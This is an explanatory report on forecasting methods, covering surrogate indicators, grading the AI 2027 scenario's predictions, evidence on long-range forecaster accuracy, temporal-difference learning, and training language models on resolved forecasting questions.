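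Before the change, 80% of keen subscribers and 20% of lukewarm ones use the service heavily. Overall, heavy users have a 0.76 chance of staying and light users have a 0.26 chance, so heavy use looks like a strong indicator of retention. The change adds attention-grabbing content, which raises heavy use to 50% among lukewarm subscribers but lowers it to 70% among keen ones. The overall share of heavy users rises from 50% to 60%, and the index predicts that retention will rise from 0.51 to 0.56. Retention instead falls to 0.49, because the keen subscribers' lost use reduces it and the lukewarm subscribers' extra use doesn't increase it.

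The company could fix the problem by recording who was keen and calculating a separate prediction for each group. It would then correctly expect 0.49. This is why X appears in Prentice's criterion, and why the method fails if an important characteristic goes unrecorded. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* proposes an estimator for cases with such hidden factors.

A forecaster who only wants to predict an outcome doesn't need a trial that captures everything that matters. If nobody changes the dose, the standard-dose records give the right forecast after each trial result. The forecast can go wrong when someone acts to improve the indicator. AI benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this because developers can train models to raise their scores, and a given score may then imply less about practical usefulness than it did for earlier models.

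### Grading the milestones of *AI 2027*

The near-term predictions in a detailed scenario can serve as questions that resolve early. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then rapidly advancing to superintelligence during 2027. It also makes dated predictions for 2025 and 2026. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the 2025 predictions with what happened.

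| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | by October |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The scenario was also broadly right that AI agents would act more like employees on coding tasks, and that personal assistants would struggle to attract widespread use. Its clearest miss was the coding test, where scores had started at 72% and risen by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test. They expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%.

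The scenario gives dates instead of probabilities, so the group could not calculate a Brier score. Instead, the group estimated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the roughly 2.7 years from the scenario's start to the end of 2027 would take about 4.2 years. The advance from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

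This calculation uses progress so far as a surrogate for future progress. *Evaluating for the long term* calls the simplest version of this method an autosurrogate. It estimates the long-run effect on a quantity from the short-run effect on the same quantity, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. For *AI 2027*, the factor comes from assuming a constant pace, and there are no earlier transitions to superintelligence from which to estimate a better one.

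The pace also depends on how the graders combine the predictions. The 65% figure is an average over categories. The median of the 15 individual predictions was 84%, but seven of those were about computing power, which the group considers less revealing. A pace of 84% would bring the end of the scenario forward by about a year, to mid-2028. The grade for a single measurement also depends on which version of the forecast it is compared with. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the group's forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, which contained an error.

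By August 2026, the group put the pace at 70–90%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the old one, because the group had dropped earlier predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the calculation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged that the scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate, but that the section on the middle of the year had been less so. The scenario had predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under state control, and this had not happened. The largest quantitative error was in the prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI.

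The three forecasters shared these grades but made different forecasts. Their median dates for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the grading. Lifland allowed more time for errors in their model and for shortages of training data. Like the second vaccine optimist, each could accept every early result and still disagree with the others about what would follow.

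Three months later, an estimate from METR changed their forecasts far more than the grading had. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR's estimate was the main reason they moved their forecasts for AI able to replace the best human researchers to 2027.

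The jump from behind schedule to ahead of it shows the weakness of assuming a constant pace and why some milestones deserve more weight than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027. They think the leading company's revenue had a 60% chance of meeting its target if this is going to happen and a 50% chance if it isn't. Meeting the target should then raise their forecast only to 34%. If they gave an acceleration like the one METR reported a 30% chance in the first case and a 4% chance in the second, observing it would raise the forecast to 76%.

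METR's figure is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. That weakens the update, because a speed-up of 1.3 times would also be unsurprising if AI were not about to replace researchers.

A scenario's early successes may also be evidence that the people who wrote it are good forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in 2021, as reading like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. But that scenario mostly extended familiar trends in AI, while the end of *AI 2027* depends on what happens after AI takes over its own development. Success on the first kind of question is evidence about the second only to the extent that forecasting skill carries over.

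Commentators who accept the same evidence still reach different conclusions. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI replacing human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. If their probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome at the end of 2027 would favour one forecast over the other by a ratio of only three to two.

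## Whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts

Questions that resolve early can be used to evaluate forecasters as well as forecasts. If someone does well on many questions that resolve within a year, people may also trust their ten-year forecasts, but this makes sense only if the skill carries over. For example, forecasting the result of a vaccine trial takes knowledge of the vaccine and of how trials usually go, while whether the vaccine will be in general use in ten years also depends on regulators, rival products and public demand.

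Superforecasters are the best-known people to have earned trust this way. They made their name in the Good Judgment Project, where most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, searched for a track record among old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but learned little because many were too vague to grade and they often lacked probabilities. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate "reliable" had to be.

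### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. One aim was to find out whether people's accuracy on short-run questions is related to their long-run forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

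The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

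Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

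Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

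The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four happened because AI improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Although the groups' overall scores were similar, their relative accuracy varied by topic, so someone choosing which group to trust about AI would want their records on AI.

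The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Why the correlations might be near zero

One possible reason is that 38 questions are too few to rank the participants reliably. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events, and by the formula given earlier, distinguishing a forecast of 10% from a correct forecast of 5% takes about 300 independent questions. Much of the ranking may therefore be luck, which is unrelated to the participants' beliefs about 2100.

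The participants were also alike in skill, which weakens any correlation with skill. Suppose short-run accuracy and belief in a high risk from AI had a correlation of 0.5 in the general population. If participants varied only 30% as much in accuracy as the population does, the correlation among them would be about 0.17. If half the variation in their measured accuracy were due to luck, it would fall to 0.12. With 169 people, an observed correlation of zero is consistent with true values from about −0.15 to 0.15, so the tournament could easily have missed this link.

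More fundamentally, the comparison is with forecasters' beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure their accuracy. Short-range skill could carry over completely without any correlation between short-range accuracy and those beliefs. Suppose the correct probability of some catastrophe is 5%. The better half of the forecasters all say 5%, while the rest are split evenly between 1% and 9%. The average belief is 5% in both halves, so the correlation is zero even though the better forecasters are right.

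People may also disagree about the distant future while agreeing about the near future. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. When people make similar short-run forecasts, the outcomes can do little to show whose long-run views are more accurate. Four months of discussion did not bring the two sides much closer. One explanation the researchers offer is that people look for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback is far off. If so, a forecaster who is careful on questions that resolve next month may be less careful on questions about 2100.

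In practice, the null result means that giving extra weight to the participants with the best short-run records would produce much the same estimates of long-run risk as ignoring the records.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, allowing a comparison of short-run accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

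### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Direct evidence on long-range accuracy comes from forecasts that political scientist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about secession and changes to national borders. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. Participants who had worked on the subject counted as specialists, and the rest were highly educated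 generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rows show the score for always forecasting how often the events actually occurred, a frequency nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
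| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. They gave an average probability of 0.72 to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 0.09 to those that did not. The others gave 0.52 and 0.13.

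Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage even at five years. The Brier score worsened by about 0.005 for each additional year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Some worsening is unavoidable, because more of the events happen over a longer period, which makes outcomes harder to predict. This doesn't explain the difference between the subjects, since the base-rate score worsened by 0.08 on both between 5 and 25 years. Over the same period, the specialists' score on nuclear weapons worsened by 0.03, while everyone's score on borders worsened by 0.09.

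With only two topics, the link between an early advantage and a slow decline could be a coincidence. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that it arises because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes borders change.

The evidence that the specialists' advantage lasted is also weaker than it looks. The researchers compared scores on 126 combinations of country and period, but only ten ended in a yes, all for India, Pakistan or North Korea. The periods also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests settled the 5-, 10- and 25-year questions from 1997 at once, so anyone who was right about Pakistan at five years was also right at 25. The specialists may have had a general skill that lasted for decades, or they may just have known more about these three countries.

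To check whether the result depended on luck, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When they added Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

The results on nuclear war were less robust. In 1997, the specialists gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73) if someone had. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had the better record does not help to estimate those risks.

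### Other evidence on distance

Studies of technology forecasts suggest a sharper decline. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 assessment by Fye and colleagues in which about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. The paper also notes that such assessments are rare. A success rate is harder to interpret than a Brier score, because it depends on how bold the forecasts were.

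The effect of distance can also depend on how it is measured. niplav, a writer who analysed forecasts from Metaculus and the similar site PredictionBook, found that forecasts made long before a question resolved were generally less accurate than those made shortly before. But forecasts on questions that stayed open longer were no less accurate overall. People ask different things about next month than about next decade, so comparing different questions mixes the effect of distance with differences in difficulty.

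A long horizon can affect forecasters' incentives as well as their knowledge. If an event happens soon, the forecaster is scored soon, but if it doesn't happen, they may not be scored until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 0.30 chance of happening within ten years and expects it to happen almost immediately if at all. If they value a reward in ten years at 60% of the same reward today, their best report under the Brier score is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70), or about 0.42. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) presents evidence that such preferences slightly distort real forecasts, mostly short-range ones, and predicts a larger effect over longer periods. A forecaster could therefore forecast honestly on monthly questions and still exaggerate on ten-year ones.

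### Language models at longer horizons

By July 2026, several AI systems had reached about the same accuracy as superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison relies on statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024. It also provides little evidence about long-range skill. ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of those resolved so far had short horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but a benchmark launched in 2024 cannot yet have graded a ten-year question.

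Simulated worlds let researchers grade distant forecasts immediately. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, and asked what would happen up to 210 turns later. They ran the game forward and scored the answers. The table shows the average Brier score of nine models and how closely the ranking of 30 models matched their ranking on ForecastBench's real-world data questions.

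| Turns ahead | Average Brier score | Rank correlation with ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.205 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.287 | 0.17 |
| 210 | 0.264 | 0.48 |

At 150 and 210 turns, the models did worse on average than if they had always answered 50%. They had little trouble reading the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly.

Models that forecast the real world well also tended to forecast well 30 turns ahead in the game Freeciv, but at 150 turns the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. It was stronger again at 210 turns, so it did not decline steadily. With only 30 models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 0.35 to 0.81 for 30 turns and −0.20 to 0.50 for 150 turns. Freeciv's computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, whereas governments and companies can do things nobody has tried before.

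Rankings can also reverse between horizons within one subject. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a model the researchers trained to forecast stocks scored 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones (higher is better), while GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, scored 48.9 and 57.4. Similarly, in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, some language models were more accurate than market prices well before an event, but markets were more accurate close to it because they absorbed news faster.

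### Choosing a forecaster and correcting a forecast

A forecaster's record can help people decide whose forecasts to use, or it can reveal an error that they then correct in a particular forecast. These two uses can lead to different conclusions, as with the two vaccine optimists from the previous section. One is wrong only about the trial, and the other is wrong only about what follows it.

On the trial question, the optimist about the trial has an expected Brier score of 0.40, and the optimist about what follows has a lower, and so better, score of 0.24. A tester who chose between them by this score would pick the wrong person, because the optimist about what follows is further off on the vaccine both today and after the trial. A tester who instead used the record to correct the optimist about the trial would replace that person's 0.8 with 0.4, keep their conditional forecasts, and get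 the right answer of 0.30 immediately.

In the 25-year study, choosing specialists would have improved forecasts about nuclear weapons more than correcting the non-specialists' probabilities. Across all periods, the non-specialists had an average Brier score of 0.057 on nuclear weapons. Miscalibration accounted for only 0.003 of that, which is the most that even a perfect correction could have removed. The specialists scored 0.034, mainly because they were better at telling which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. On borders, neither approach would have helped much, since calibration was already good and the specialists were no better than the rest.

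When nobody knows which forecasters to choose, averaging their forecasts is a useful alternative. In the study, combining many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast beat individual forecasters by a much larger margin than the best group beat the worst. Scoring forecasters against a crowd can identify skilled people sooner, but the evidence for this also comes from questions that resolved within a year.

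Choosing the better forecasters or averaging everyone's forecasts cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so even the better group should have forecast more of it. The results of the four resolved AI questions are a reason to raise forecasts of AI capabilities by 2030. The right change to a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 depends on how much rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe, and none of the 38 resolved questions tested that.

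## Training on successive forecasts with few final outcomes

A person can correct a long-range forecast by hand if they know which part is wrong. Developers of AI forecasters would rather correct these errors through training, but final outcomes, the natural training target, are scarce. Temporal-difference learning trains each forecast toward the next one, and only the last forecast toward the outcome.

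### Learning from the next forecast

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains the idea with a weather forecaster who each day estimates the chance of rain on Saturday. The forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual method waits until Saturday and then moves Monday's forecast toward 100% or 0%. A temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a version of this method in 1959.

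In the simplest case, a program stores one forecast for each situation. If pₜ is the forecast at one step and pₜ₊₁ is the forecast at the next, the update is

new pₜ = pₜ + α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ),

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The last forecast moves toward the outcome y instead. If the forecasts come from a model with adjustable weights, the change in the weights is α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) times the gradient of pₜ, which measures how much pₜ responds to each weight. The later forecast serves as a fixed target, so the forecaster gains nothing by distorting it.

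The forecaster gives the vaccine a probability of 0.60 today and would give it 0.84 after a successful trial or 0.28 after a failed one. With α = 0.1, a success raises the first forecast for the next comparable vaccine to 0.624, and a failure lowers it to 0.568. Trials succeed 40% of the time, so over many vaccines the first forecast settles around 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.50.

Sutton also defined a blend of this method and ordinary training on outcomes. The error in today's forecast is the sum of two changes:

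y − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (y − p₁).

Ordinary training uses the whole sum, and the simplest temporal-difference method uses only the first change. The blend multiplies each later change by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to travel back. In the vaccine example, this moves today's forecast toward

(1 − λ)p₁ + λy.

If λ is 0, the target is next year's forecast, and if λ is 1, it is the final outcome. With λ = 0.3, if the trial succeeds and next year's forecast is 0.84 but the final outcome is no, the target is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.59.

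### Sutton's random walks

Sutton tested the blend on a row of seven positions, A to G. Each walk starts at D, the middle position, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The program had to learn the probability of finishing at G from each of the five inner positions. The correct probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each, tried seven values of λ, and measured the root mean squared error of the learned probabilities.

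In the first experiment, the program went through each training set repeatedly until its forecasts stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The original graph of these results was wrong. The corrected graph in the journal's *Erratum* shows forecast errors between about 0.19 and 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01.

λ = 1 gives the closest possible fit to the outcomes in the training set, but the outcomes of only ten walks depend heavily on luck, so a close fit also fits the luck. Sutton proved that λ = 0 instead converges to the forecasts implied by the most likely model of how the walk moves from one position to the next.

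In the second experiment, the program trained on each walk only once, and all its forecasts started at 0.5. The best value of λ was about 0.3, and λ = 1 was again the worst. With λ = 0, the outcome's effect moves back only one step at a time. After a first walk from D through E and F to G, only the forecast for F changes, whereas a higher λ also changes those for E and D. Replaying the data lets the outcome affect the earlier forecasts even with λ = 0, and a developer with few outcomes can easily replay them.

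A later forecast can be a better training target than the final result. Suppose a game player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to the bad one, and then wins. Ordinary training on the result would rate the unfamiliar position as a win. Temporal-difference learning would give it a 10% chance of winning, which is closer to the truth if the win was luck.

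The method fails if the outcome from the bad position depends on how the player reached it. Sutton describes a case in which players usually lose from the bad position but always win if they reached it from the unfamiliar one. The higher-dose vaccine poses the same problem, because a successful trial is weaker evidence of eventual success at that dose than at the standard one.

### What changes without final outcomes

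If trial results keep arriving but final outcomes do not, training changes the first forecast and leaves the two year-one forecasts at their starting values. The table shows the forecasts that training leads to for four of the earlier forecasters. Each cell lists today's forecast, the forecast after a success and the forecast after a failure.

| Forecaster | Before training | Many trials, no final outcomes | Many trials and final outcomes |
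|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic about the trial | 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| Wrong starting belief | 0.60, 0.84, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.84, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| Reversed | 0.40, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |
| Never moves | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |

Training on trial results alone fully corrects the forecaster whose only mistake was about the trial. It doesn't change the reversed forecaster's first forecast, which already equals the average of the later ones. In general, a forecast trained on later forecasts acquires any average bias they have.

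The table describes a program that stores each forecast separately. In a language model, the same weights produce all three forecasts, so training the first will also shift the other two. Without final outcomes, there is no training signal to make those shifts more accurate.

### When chaining saves data

In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) work out how much data a chain of predictions can save when final outcomes arrive slowly. Their main example is a company testing 100 versions of a web page. A few visitors click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy something. The direct method estimates each version's sales rate from its own visitors. The chained method multiplies each version's click rate by a single estimate of the purchase rate at checkout, learned from visitors to all 100 versions.

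As an invented example, suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 10% of those who click buy, so the true sales rate is 1%. The standard error is 0.31 percentage points for the direct estimate and 0.10 for the chained one. The direct method would need ten times as many visitors to be as precise.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that the saving depends on the extent to which different starting points lead to the same later situations. With only one starting point, as in the vaccine example so far, chaining saves nothing. It multiplies the share of trials that succeed by the share of successes that end in a yes, then adds the same product for failures, which gives the overall share of yes outcomes.

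Now suppose there are K kinds of vaccine, equally common and with the same trial success rate, and that a given trial result means the same for all of them. With plenty of data, the mean squared error of the chained estimate, as a fraction of the direct one, is

(0.06 + 0.15/K) / 0.21.

The 0.06 is uncertainty about the trial, which only trials of the same kind of vaccine can resolve. The 0.15 is uncertainty about what happens after the trial, which data from all kinds can help resolve. The fraction is 1 for one kind of vaccine and 0.29 for 100 kinds.

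Chaining helps even more for comparing two starting points. If two vaccines share two conditional forecasts that are each 0.10 too high, the error cancels out of the difference between the vaccines. In one of Cheikhi and Russo's simulations, with 2,000 sequences of 120 steps, chaining cut the mean squared error about fivefold for a single starting point and up to a hundredfold for the difference between two.

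A chain can also combine cases that a developer has watched for only a short time. Demographers calculate life expectancy this way, using one year's deaths at every age instead of following a generation to its end. A developer could group vaccines by the number of years since their trials succeeded and, for each group, record what share of the vaccines not yet in general use reach it this year. If the share is 10% for each of the first nine years, the chain gives a vaccine a 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61 chance of reaching general use within nine years of a successful trial. This takes only one year of observation. The method also works if the shares differ from year to year, but it assumes that today's vaccines will fare at each later age as older vaccines do now.

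All these savings assume that the present situation contains everything relevant about the past. If the design of a web page also affects whether people buy at the checkout, the pooled estimate is biased. A developer can avoid the bias by recording which page each visitor came from, but then no two versions share a situation and the saving disappears. This tradeoff is severe for language models, because a model given the full news history never encounters the same situation twice. Any saving depends on which differences the model learns to ignore, and Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance bias against savings.

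### How many final outcomes it takes

The last forecast in the chain needs real outcomes, and how many it needs depends on the size of the error. As before, an error of d on an event with probability q worsens the Brier score by d² on average, with a variance of 4d²q(1 − q).

The reversed forecaster's year-one forecast is off by 0.5 whatever the trial result, so the average gap from the correct forecaster is 0.25. The variance is 4 × 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.24 after a success and 4 × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.09 after a failure. Weighted by how often each happens, it is 0.15. With n independent vaccines, the average gap has a standard error of √(0.15/n). The expected gap is twice that when

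n = 4 × 0.15 / 0.25² = 9.6,

or about 10 final outcomes.

Another forecaster might say 0.7 after a success, where 0.6 is right, and correctly say 0.1 after a failure. The gap is then 0.01 after a success, with a variance of 4 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.0096, and zero after a failure. Averaged over all vaccines, the gap is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The variance over all vaccines is 0.4 × (0.0096 + 0.01²) − 0.004² = 0.00386, so

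n = 4 × 0.00386 / 0.004² ≈ 970.

Only the 390 or so of these vaccines with successful trials provide any evidence. Scoring today's forecast instead would make the error harder to detect, because that forecast would be 0.34 instead of 0.30, a difference that would take about 2,100 final outcomes to detect.

Two standard errors is a lenient standard, because the observed gap will fall below it by chance about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing it, the required numbers of outcomes roughly double, to 19 and 1,900. A few dozen independent ten-year outcomes would be enough to find a gross misreading of trials. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.6 would take more than even the Superforecasters' 554 resolved questions.

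### Language models trained on resolved questions

Developers already train language models on thousands of outcomes by using questions that resolve quickly. In 2025, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reported that a small model trained on prediction-market questions could match or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that another model had written from news articles. Qwen3-32B saw only news from before the question date and answered each question four times, reasoning separately each time. Each answer's reward was its logarithmic score. Training then made the reasoning behind answers that scored above average more likely and the reasoning behind the rest less likely. A third model determined the outcomes using later news,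 without seeing the forecasts.

All the test questions came from after the training period. Training improved the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model with seven times as many parameters but without this training scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven answers from the original model gave only 0.239, so training did much more than average out noise.

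The choice of score makes some difference too. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The original model had a Brier score of 0.186 on 965 later questions. Training with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score lowered this to 0.165, while the least effective rule, which puts most weight on forecasts near 0.5, lowered it to 0.173. The model trained with the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained with the Brier score was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The main comparison used one training run per rule, and the small differences in overall accuracy changed when the researchers repeated two of the runs.

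Yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal because poor reasoning can still reach the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* therefore uses questions with short written answers, such as the name of a country's next prime minister. Its automated process turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 training questions. Rewarding only correct answers harmed calibration, while rewarding only a version of the Brier score made the model explore too little on hard questions. The final reward combines the two.

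None of this provides long-range outcomes, because each question has to come from the period after the model's training text ends. Each new model is trained on more recent text, which makes older questions useless for training. Developers who replace their models every few months therefore always work with horizons of weeks or months.

### Several dates and one outcome

One outcome can be used to score several forecasts. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news, read it and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 event-date pairs. During training, the model received a Brier score for each dated forecast, based on the event's known outcome.

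Training on multiple forecast dates for each of 1,028 events lowered the average Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, so it can be as high as 2. Giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. A model trained on the same events with only one date for each scored 0.668, so the extra dates improved the forecasts without any extra outcomes. The advantage over single-date training was 0.072 for forecasts more than 14 days ahead and 0.017 for those within three days. On a second set of questions, it was only 0.012 overall. The trained model's logarithmic score was still 0.40 per question worse than the market crowd's.

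The researchers checked whether the model had become better at finding evidence or at interpreting it. They gave several readers, including other companies' models, the articles that the trained and untrained models had collected. Every reader forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from being better at turning evidence into probabilities.

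The method scores every forecast against the final outcome and none against the next forecast, so it is not temporal-difference learning. In Sutton's blend, this corresponds to λ = 1. The method gets more training signal from each outcome, but it can't score any forecast until the outcome is known. The 3,965 forecasts share 1,028 outcomes, so they contain much less evidence than 3,965 separate events would.

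In one version of the system, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next. This version scored 0.630, slightly worse than the version without a notebook. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a useful note receives no credit for the later forecasts it improves. They leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) describes a possible approach from research on robots, which credits each action with the change in the probability of success that follows it. If those probabilities are correct, this gives the same training signal on average as crediting every action with the final result. A developer would need a correct estimate of how well the later forecasts will score to credit notes in the same way. For ten-year questions, that estimate would depend on final outcomes, which are scarce.

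### A normalization that distorts probabilities

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can teach a model to misreport probabilities even with plenty of outcomes and a proper scoring rule. The model answers the same question several times. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division is meant to keep rewards on a similar scale across questions.

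Suppose a model gives the vaccine a probability of 0.2 in half of its answers and 0.4 in the other half. The correct forecast is 0.30, so training should not favor either answer. The table shows the reward for answering 0.4, using the negative Brier score. Answering 0.2 gets the same reward with the opposite sign.

| Final outcome | Probability | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
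|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | +0.14 | +1 |
| No | 0.7 | −0.06 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.4 |

Subtracting the average keeps the two answers in balance, because a yes is rarer but has a larger effect on training. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both outcomes the same effect, so the model learns to prefer 0.2 because no is more frequent. If its later answers were spread around 0.2, the same thing would happen again, and the forecast would keep falling toward zero even though the event happens 30% of the time.

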